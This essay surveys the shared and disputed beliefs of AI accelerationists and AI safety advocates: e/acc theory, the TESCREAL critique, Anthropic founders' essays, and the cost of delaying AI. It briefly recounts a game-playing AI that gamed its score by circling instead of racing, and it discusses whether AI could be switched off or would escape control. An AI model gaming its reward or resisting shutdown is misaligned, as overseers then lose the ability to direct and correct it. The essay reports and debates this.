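# Common ground between AI accelerationists and AI safety advocates

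## The two camps and how to tell agreement from rhetoric

Accelerationists and AI safety advocates are opposing camps in the public debate over how fast to build artificial intelligence. Accelerationists hold that AI, and technology in general, should advance as fast as possible, with few legal limits. AI safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction, and that this risk calls for research, rules or a slower pace. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, describes a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices and focused on extreme promises and threats. Many of these promises and threats come from the two camps.

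AI accelerationists and AI safety advocates treat each other as enemies, but they share several beliefs, and since 2023 people on each side have appealed to these as common ground. Such appeals are easy to make even where the two sides disagree, since two people can both denounce "concentrated power" and have entirely different culprits in mind.

### Accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, dates the earliest known posts to May 31 and June 1, 2022, when a handful of pseudonymous users took credit for a new philosophy. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many AI safety advocates come from that movement. In December 2023, Forbes identified the owner of the leading e/acc account, Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI hardware startup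 Extropic (Fortune, 2023).

Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, set out the theory on July 10, 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one such form, and it replicates because more organisms use up more energy. Intelligence helps life find resources. Capitalism, on their account, is a larger intelligence that steers resources to whoever can use them. They conclude that the universe favours bigger and smarter civilisations, and e/acc proposes to follow this "will of the universe".

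They argue against regulation by analogy with biology. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, as they state it, holds that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They apply this to companies and technologies, arguing that civilisation adapts faster when experiments are more varied. In their view, regulators reduce this variety, work from crude models of a chaotic system, and sit at the top of a hierarchy that fails if they are corrupt.

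Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, calls England's theory contested. Even if the theory holds, the fact that the universe tends toward something is no reason to help it along. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The more relevant problem here is with the argument from Fisher, because variety speeds up adaptation in a population that survives its failures. The theorem is no reassurance if a single failed experiment could end the population, which is the case that worries AI safety advocates.

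In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote a plainer creed, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which argues from economics. He writes that growth can come from population, natural resources or technology, and that technology is the only perpetual source because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He says free markets use technology better than any planner could. He also says AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and war, and he calls the deaths that a slower pace would allow "a form of murder". He describes his enemies as bad ideas, not bad people, and lists "existential risk" among the names of a campaign against technology. Beff Jezos heads his list of the movement's patron saints. Andreessen's firm was still promoting the text on January 1, 2026, when it reposted a conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with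 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023).

Accelerationists agree on little beyond their opposition to a slowdown. Nick Davidov, an AI investor, told Dodds that progress creates the resources to repair the damage it does. Others treat the physics almost as a religion. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not stay human, while Andreessen calls the union of technology and markets perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is".

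There is little evidence on how many people hold each view. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a hostile but careful account from the safety side, Mowshowitz (2023) interprets Verdon as willing to accept human extinction. He adds that in surveys perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed that position, but he gives no sample size. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports an informal Twitter poll in which e/accs split about evenly between left and right. We found no survey of self-described accelerationists' attitudes to technology in general.

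There is better data on how the public receives their message. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against limits on state AI laws. They showed respondents Andreessen's claim, without his name, that AI may be the "best" thing our civilisation has created and that developing it is a moral obligation. Among voters, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

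### AI safety advocates

For years, AI safety was a small research field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the risks of AI in 2005. The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought those worries to the public. In March 2023, according to The New Atlantis, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The first thousand or so signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, so the safety camp includes people who run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

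Opinions vary widely. *Polls on de/accelerating AI*, a questionnaire on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists separate options for a ban on training above a certain size, a pause after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, a pause now if every country joins, a pause now by one country alone, a shutdown for decades, and never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at any task. It also asks whether a person can in good conscience take a job advancing capabilities at a lab. Yudkowsky is near the restrictive end of the range, having called for a worldwide ban on complex AI development, backed by military force. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is between the camps and proposes speeding up defensive technologies first.

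In surveys, the typical AI safety researcher favors slowing down. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Berg later wrote that the sample broadly supports pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon"; the other options were never, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. This evidence suggests that they object to the timing and conditions of AGI. Field did not ask what they think of technology in general.

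The hostility follows fairly directly from what each side believes. On Andreessen's view, people who delay AI are letting patients die. Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, told Dodds that we are "absolutely facing an extinction threat", which would mean that people who rush AI may kill everyone. Each camp also takes an unflattering view of the other's motives. Accelerationists speak of "doomers" and "decels", and Verdon has called effective altruism a "death cult". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls e/acc a "balm" for well-paid researchers who automate other people's jobs.

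This habit can hide agreement. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, e/acc supporters saw it as a doomer coup, since some directors had ties to effective altruism. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that extinction played little part, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was centralising power and escaping oversight. An opponent of unaccountable hierarchies might have been expected to consider that complaint.

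### Four shared positions

The overlap comes down to four statements. The support for them is uneven.

1. AI will transform the world. Andreessen writes that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff". The Center for AI Safety's statement begins: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Nobody writes either sentence about an ordinary consumer product.

2. Abundance is good. Andreessen wants "everything cheap, and everything abundant". On the safety side the nearest thing in the surveys is the answer most of Field's safety researchers picked, "eventually, but not soon". It is indirect evidence, since a person could want AGI for reasons other than plenty.

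3. State censorship is dangerous. "Our enemy is speech control and thought control," Andreessen writes. Mowshowitz, on the unmasking of Verdon, writes that there is "absolutely nothing wrong with using a pseudonym". That is a defence of an opponent's freedom to speak, but against a magazine and not a government, so this match is the loosest of the four.

4. Concentrated power is dangerous. Andreessen's list of enemies includes "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels". Critch wants "a diversely representative set of people who get to say no" before anyone imposes a serious AI risk on society.

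The fourth position causes the most confusion because the camps disagree about where the danger lies. Andreessen trusts markets to prevent monopolies and fears central planning. Critch wants the public to be able to veto what companies build, which accelerationists see as just another form of central planning.

The two fears overlap in regulatory capture, the bending of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Suppose a government requires a costly licence to train a large model. A rich lab can pay for the licence and the lawyers, but a startup cannot and drops out. The rich lab also has expertise that officials lack, so it helps write the next version of the rule. A law against dangerous AI then protects the biggest developers from competition. The New Atlantis reports that some observers saw this motive in the labs' calls for oversight in 2023, when Altman told the Senate that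 OpenAI wanted to work with the government. A firm can also capture a regulator by weakening rules, so the same suspicion can apply to Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI companies and, as Toscano and Stone note, sent Congress its own nine-point plan for federal AI rules.

### Why a shared premise leads to opposite conclusions

People's views on what to do about AI depend both on how powerful they think it will become and on whether they think people can correct a very powerful system once it goes wrong. If people can, delay forgoes benefits and any damage is repairable, but if they can't, the first serious mistake may leave no chance to recover. Andreessen says explicitly that "we are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology".

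Field found the same divide among AI experts, whose answers fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a "controllable tool" and the other as an "uncontrollable agent". Respondents in the first cluster tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and they wanted AGI sooner. The statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" separated the groups especially well. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

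Safety researchers agreed more strongly than the other groups that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, averaging 3.57, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Their view of AI's power is therefore closer to that of accelerationists than to that of most of their own colleagues. They were at the far extreme on the off switch question, with an average of 1.29.

These numbers deserve caution because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, about ten people, but their averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The correlations also don't show which belief came first, since someone who already wants AGI soon has a motive to believe that an AI could be switched off.

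Not every dispute between the camps is about facts. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thinks that he and Verdon predict much the same outcome but that Verdon likes it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post disagreed, arguing that Verdon expects markets and evolution to favour conscious, valuable minds, so on his view acceleration would not end in slaughter. If the commenter is right, even this dispute depends on a prediction, though one that is very hard to test in advance. For the e/acc majority who do want humans to survive, the question of control seems to matter most.

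### Four levels of agreement

Because shared language and shared premises can coexist with opposite policies, it helps to grade agreement by what it commits people to.

| Level | Example | Evidence that places a case here |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | Bayeslord supports "alignment" and means reliability engineering; many safety researchers mean control over a system smarter than its makers | Matching phrases whose meanings or targets differ once each side spells them out |
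| Same premise | Both camps expect AI to transform the world; one wants speed, the other delay | Each side states the belief and relies on it in its own arguments |
| Same proposal | Hypothetical: people from both camps sign a letter for the same whistleblower law | One specific request, with named supporters from both camps |
| Same action at a cost | Hypothetical: an AI investor and a safety group both pay to promote a rule that would reduce the investor's returns | Money, votes, contracts or allies that people on both sides gave up or put at risk |

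A case's level is the highest one that people from both camps reach. If one side makes a concession and the other only praises it, the praise does not count as action.

Joint opposition to a bill can be mistaken for agreement. An accelerationist may oppose the bill because it is too strict, while an advocate of a halt may oppose it because it is too weak. Their shared opposition reaches the third level only if they also agree on what should replace the bill.

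Telling agreement from rhetoric also requires asking who would lose money, customers or friends if the proposal succeeded, and whether they knew that when they backed it. An investor who demands that a competitor slow down gives up nothing. A frontier lab that endorses an expensive licence may look as if it is making a sacrifice, but it could gain overall if the licence keeps out smaller rivals.

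## Belief that AI will be transformative: critics who see one ideology

Some critics see the fight between accelerationists and AI safety advocates as a dispute within one movement. They think the two camps want much the same future and disagree about how carefully to build it. Most of these critics work in or near AI ethics, which studies harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, disinformation and the exploitation of low-paid workers.

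### The TESCREAL argument

The best-known version comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement they now oppose. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to re-engineer the human species, for instance to live indefinitely.
- Extropianism: a libertarian transhumanism, and the name under which transhumanists first organised in the late 1980s.
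- Singularitarianism: technological progress will soon outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI improves itself.
- Cosmism: humans will merge with machines, spread through space and redesign it.
- Rationalism: the community that grew out of LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to improve people's reasoning.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important things in ethics.

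In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres treats the seven ideologies as one entity stretching from the late 1980s to the present, with each growing out of earlier ones and often sharing their members. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel were early Extropians, and Goertzel later wrote a cosmist manifesto. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. Torres also traces the ideologies back to eugenics through Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

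Gebru and Torres published the academic version in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, that its prejudices survive among the people building AGI, and that those people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can write safety protocols for those. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, stresses that they prefer such systems because nobody agrees on what AGI is. Globaia also cautions that not everyone linked to these ideologies holds all of their views.

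Effective accelerationism isn't one of the seven ideologies in the TESCREAL acronym. Torres linked it to them in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a Truthdig article published after OpenAI's board fired Altman. On an imaginary map of ideologies measuring five feet by five, Torres places accelerationism and effective altruism "about an inch apart" and AI ethics about three feet from both. Torres calls the conflict between doomers and accelerationists a "family dispute" and counts both groups as variants of the same movement.

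The technology critic Molly White reached a similar view, drawing less on intellectual history. Her essay *Effective obfuscation* (2023), in the newsletter Citation Needed, describes both creeds as a thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's usual greed and ego. She writes that both assume a super-powerful AI is imminent, and that adherents of either can use their creed to justify almost anything.

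These critics claim that the camps share a forecast about AI, values about the far future, and interests as members of one industry. These are separate claims, and the evidence for each is quite different.

### A shared forecast

The claim about the forecast is correct, and even the critics' opponents accept it. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a rebuttal in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can only have their argument because they have so much in common. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that the future will get strange quickly, and that AI will strongly influence how it goes. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. Torres could fairly reply that the similarities are real, but people who share these beliefs can still want different policies.

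Fisher and Severini (2025) argue more formally that whether AGI will transform society is a question prior to whether the transformation will help or harm, so an answer to one leaves the other open. The underlying worldview also settles little about policy. Torres, for example, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, according to Brennan. That puts Torres much closer to Yudkowsky on policy than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen, even though Yudkowsky and Andreessen are an inch apart on the map.

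Many critics also think the forecast is wrong. White thinks talk of AI turning everyone into paperclips, or curing every disease, draws attention away from underpaid labour and biased algorithms. *Disabling Intelligences* (Quinn, May 2026), a review of a book on AI and eugenics, calls it "hyperbolic" to ask whether AI will surpass human intelligence.

That position became much harder to hold during the year, as AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes how Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving the subject for AI safety. Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of research he liked doing, and he feared that AI could kill everyone. Critics can't dismiss the shared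 forecast as a delusion after such progress in mathematics, but the progress doesn't show that Tsimerman's fear is justified, or make a biased hiring system any less biased.

Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, warns journalists that our species will probably die out if the companies succeed in building a superintelligence that serves their worldview. This warning makes sense only if such a machine might be possible.

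### Shared values about the far future

Torres has good evidence that some leading figures in both camps hope for a vast civilisation in space. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, writes that if future people are well off enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. Toby Ord, another longtermist, extends the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use, to include a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe. Verdon wants civilisation to move up the same scale. He has also said that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things".

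Some safety advocates describe themselves as accelerationists with an exception. When someone on Twitter asked for a name for people who are e/acc about everything but nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, said he was basically e/acc on everything except trying to build human-level AI. These remarks show that both men like technology, which is much weaker common ground than a shared plan for the galaxy.

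Torres acknowledges that the cosmic ambitions also differ. Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as possible, while longtermists want to create as much moral value as possible. Torres answers that using more energy might be the best way to create more value. That depends on whether the users are conscious, since a galaxy of machines that feel nothing could use all the energy of its stars without creating any value. Verdon does call the loss of consciousness the worst possible outcome, so his goal is closer to the longtermists' than his emphasis on energy suggests.

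In September 2026 Torres began a series on the extinction debate that takes the argument about values much further. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) starts from the term "existential risk", which Bostrom introduced in 2002 and which Torres paraphrases as any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia of digital posthumans. Torres defines the alignment problem as how to stop a superintelligence from causing an existential catastrophe, and infers that an "aligned" superintelligence is one that delivers the utopia. Torres argues that posthumans would then replace us, and concludes that the aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly "pro-extinctionist".

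The last step of the argument is the weakest. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres admits that a person can want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, but rejects this hope as implausible because posthumans would have no reason to keep us around. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't show that people who hope for coexistence secretly want extinction.

A definition from 2002 also doesn't determine what people worry about now. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out the official case of Yudkowsky's institute in five points: AI won't stop at human level, it will probably pursue goals, the goals will probably be wrong, building it would then be lethal, and governments can still prevent this. None of the five requires a view about digital posthumans. Gowers, who is thinking about his one-year-old grandson, counts only people alive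 today. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.1% of the current population. A longtermist calculation would start from Bostrom's estimate of at least 10^58 future digital people.

Neither side in this dispute has counted how many safety advocates hold the cosmic view. Brennan says it isn't uncommon for effective altruists to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, but gives no figure. Torres relies mostly on famous people, such as Elon Musk, an early signatory of the 2023 letter asking for a pause. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning humanity. Musk's example shows that a person can hold the cosmic view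 and still call for a pause, but it is little evidence of what the thousands of less famous people who want one believe.

### Shared interests as one industry

White asks where to find the billionaires who adopted an "effective -ism" and then decided their own wealth was indefensible. She grants that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly, but objects that both philosophies happen to suit people who are getting rich from technology.

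Torres, by contrast, writes in *The Media Is Failing Us* that the founders of the same AI companies set out to realise a techno-utopian vision, and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. If Torres is right, White's account of the philosophy as a cover story doesn't fit the founders very well.

The question became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies issued louder warnings while preparing to sell shares to the public. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, argued that the warnings conceal reactionary aims. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, was also sceptical and noted the timing, but granted that worries about AI's dangers had motivated many of the labs' founders for years.

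In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on October 15, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tries to refute the cynical explanations. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also points to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions.

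This is strong evidence against a plot, though Alexander claims slightly more than it supports. He says researchers outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, but the figures he quotes don't compare the two groups. He also counts the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023 to warn about AI.

Alexander's most interesting evidence is that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he had any job in technology. If his concern is that old, he can't have invented it to sell shares. But Torres could also use this evidence. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a New York Times profile in which Amodei, in 2007, enthuses to a friend about a book on the Singularity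 by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Alexander and Torres therefore agree that Amodei is sincere, though this reassures Alexander and alarms Torres.

Sincere safety advocates can still depend on the AI industry. In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash, who is in the safety field, says that many newcomers hope to work at a frontier lab one day and know that public criticism would end their chances. Labs, and a funder that Akash considers friendly to them, also control much of the field's money. This dependence could make safety advocates too gentle with the labs, and it is one source of the charge that some of them have joined the AI race themselves. Such dependence doesn't apply to a tenured mathematician and hardly applies to someone who has just given up his equity.

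### Ethics, safety and accelerationism

The two camps look so close to Torres partly because of Torres's own perspective. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Olle Häggström (2024) starts from the quarrel between the two fields, adds accelerationism as a third camp, and asks which two of the three belong together. Häggström, a mathematician who works mainly on the safety side, finds that people have already proposed all three pairings.

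| Allies | Opponent | What the allies share |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and accelerationism | Safety | Doubt that AI could cause extinction; a critic from each camp argued this side of a public debate in June 2023 |
| Ethics and safety | Accelerationism | Concern about AI's risks and a preference for caution; Häggström favours this pairing |
| Safety and accelerationism | Ethics | A common history and a hope for superintelligence; this is Torres's pairing |

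Häggström thought Torres's pairing "patently absurd" until he read the argument, but now grants that some of its sociology is right. The lab leaders who signed the 2023 warning about extinction kept racing to develop AI, and for years safety researchers avoided talking about slowing down because they feared sounding like Luddites. He regards Gebru and Torres's use of this history as finger-pointing, and also accuses them of quoting Hinton misleadingly. They quoted Hinton as saying that the threat from superhuman AI was more serious than bias and discrimination, but cut his last 14 words, which said that those problems were happening now and needed urgent attention.

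He also tests the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. A study by Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters of spring 2023. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems. Häggström calls both studies preliminary, and Grunewald's can't separate the effect of the letters from that of other events that year. Still, the studies are better evidence than either side's impressions, and they suggest that White is wrong on this point.

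The critics have not softened their position. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, builds on Gebru and Torres to argue that the promised utopia leaves out Black and marginalised people. Torres is also founding an anti-TESCREAL institute. An alliance between AI ethics and AI safety advocates therefore looks distant, even though both groups want limits on AI companies.

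Accelerationists and safety advocates both rely on the premise that AI will transform the world, but they have made no joint proposal based on it. If anything, the belief makes them fight harder.

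## Enthusiasm for abundance: optimistic essays and the accelerationist reply

Surveys reveal little about how much AI safety advocates want the abundance that AI could bring, but their essays reveal more. In two of the most optimistic, founders of Anthropic, a frontier lab that also campaigns for AI regulation, promise at least as much as Andreessen does.

### What Amodei and Clark expect

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects the label "doomer". He writes that he focuses on AI's risks because they are the only obstacle to a very good future. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI model. Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for weeks, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

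Amodei bases his forecasts on how much he thinks extra intelligence would speed up each field. In biology, he estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Amodei infers that talent is the main shortage and that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. He doubts it could speed them up a hundredfold, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

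If he is right, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after such an AI arrives. He expects:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths;
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years;
- cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction;
- in a "dream scenario", economic growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's current income per person within a decade.

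He is less confident about growth than about medicine, and sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also write of "a century in a decade", but they list abundance among the challenges society has to prepare for.

Amodei shares some of the accelerationists' complaints. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines for COVID, and he thinks they arguably should have taken about two.

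This is in tension with Amodei's main reason for talking mostly about risk. He says market forces will deliver AI and many of its benefits anyway, while the size of the risks depends on what people do, so effort spent on the risks achieves more. But markets did not deliver cheap nuclear power, so his own example gives some support to accelerationists' fear that the same will happen with AI.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, made a more anxious case in a speech at a conference in Berkeley. He published it in his newsletter that October as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" (Clark 2025, *Import AI 431*). He calls himself a technology optimist, mainly meaning that he expects AI to become extremely powerful soon. He is also optimistic that people can align it, but he is "deeply afraid" that they will fail.

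Clark compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when we turn on the light, we find real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. He complains that some people spend heavily to persuade the public that AI is "just a machine, and machines are things we master", a view very close to Andreessen's.

Clark's fear comes partly from an AI that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing video game, which he and Amodei described in 2016. The AI never finished the race because it could score more by driving in circles, hitting the same targets and setting itself on fire. Clark thinks that language models trained to be helpful have the same basic problem, since their developers can reward only a rough approximation of what they want. He also noted that AI systems had begun to write parts of the tools used to build their successors.

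His policy request is modest by comparison. He wants the labs to listen to the public's worries, and he wants the public to force the labs to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

### The quarrel with David Sacks

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, answered Clark by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports the exchange that followed. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using California to impose laws on the whole country. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against President Trump, and Elon Musk endorsed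 Sacks.

In an October 21 statement seeking common ground, Amodei strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should maximise helpful applications, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimise harmful ones. It is hard to think of anyone who disagrees with that. The statement shows that both sides start from the shared premise that AI's benefits are valuable, but it led to no joint proposal.

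It also required no sacrifice from anyone. Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic, and Musk owned xAI, a rival lab that Hoffman had left off his list of responsible companies.

According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), many accelerationists share Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture, and add that talk of existential danger gives the big labs an excuse to keep their models closed.

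The suspicion is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit Clark's speech well, because publishing data costs a startup far less than obtaining a licence. Anthropic was also the only major lab to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading labs. If the law mainly protected big companies from small ones, the other big companies would have had the same reason to support it. Anthropic's reputation may still have benefited. Vox points out that accelerationists, for their part, seldom admit how well their own principles suit their investments.

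### What a year of delay costs

If both camps expect AI to cure most diseases, it can seem perverse for either to want it later. This is the basis for Andreessen's charge that a slower pace kills people. To judge that charge, we need to compare the harm done by waiting with the risk that waiting removes, and the result depends heavily on whose lives we count.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives. He concluded that safety should take priority over speed, even though the estimate seems like an overwhelming argument for speed.

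Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable. Delaying it by 10 million years would lose 1% of its value, which is as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain. The break-even delay is longer if survival is doubtful, because a delay loses nothing in the cases where humanity dies anyway. At a 50% chance of survival, it is nearly 20 million years.

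A narrower calculation includes only people who are alive today. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If a successful AI would end most deaths, a one-year delay would lose about 0.75% of the people it could have saved. The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk that AI kills everyone by at least roughly 0.75 percentage points.

| Delay | Cut in risk needed, counting a billion-year future | Cut in risk needed, counting only people now alive |
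|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0000001 points | 0.75 points |
| 10 years | 0.000001 points | about 7.5 points |
| 10 million years | 1 point | everyone now alive would already have died |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, because a person who dies waiting loses only the *chance* that AI would have saved them. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all at about 50%. At that level of risk, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by only about 0.38 percentage points to be justified. Anyone who puts the total risk below 0.75% can't justify even a one-year delay on these terms, since a delay can't remove more risk than there is.

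Both calculations assume that the delay lowers the risk and ends on schedule, and that AI would otherwise deliver its benefits. The billion-year version also assumes that we can predict how our choices affect the distant future, and that extinction would destroy its value.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, disputes most of the assumptions that favour caution. He points out that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years, let alone a billion. He also argues that while an asteroid could leave a dead planet, an AI that killed us would presumably build a civilisation of its own and might spread through space. He thinks this would be a terrible disaster for eight billion people, but not the loss of the whole future.

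A commenter, Charlie Guthmann, gave a good reply to both points. He argued that someone watching the first humans appear could not have predicted history in detail, but might have guessed that it would go badly for chimpanzees. He also cares about what the future contains, beyond whether anything lives in it, and he suspects that an AI that wiped us out would make poor use of the universe by his values.

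The dispute about whether delay lowers risk matters more, because it affects both calculations. Barnett thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that a pause would barely reduce it. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Another commenter, titotal, called this an odd reason to accelerate, since people find it harder to adapt when change is very fast. Learning this way also requires that people survive the early failures. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, and on that view a few years spent finding better methods could reduce the risk by tens of percentage points.

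Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point because, he says, nearly a billion people would die waiting. At the current death rate the figure is closer to 600 million, but his answer is still right if only living people count. He and a safety advocate who also cares mainly about living people could agree to weigh deaths during a delay against the reduction in risk, and disagree only about how much each year of delay would reduce it.

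### Bostrom's case for an early launch

In February 2026 Bostrom returned to the subject with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which works through the case for living people in detail. The paper responds to a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom observes that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, at a rate of 170,000 people a day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

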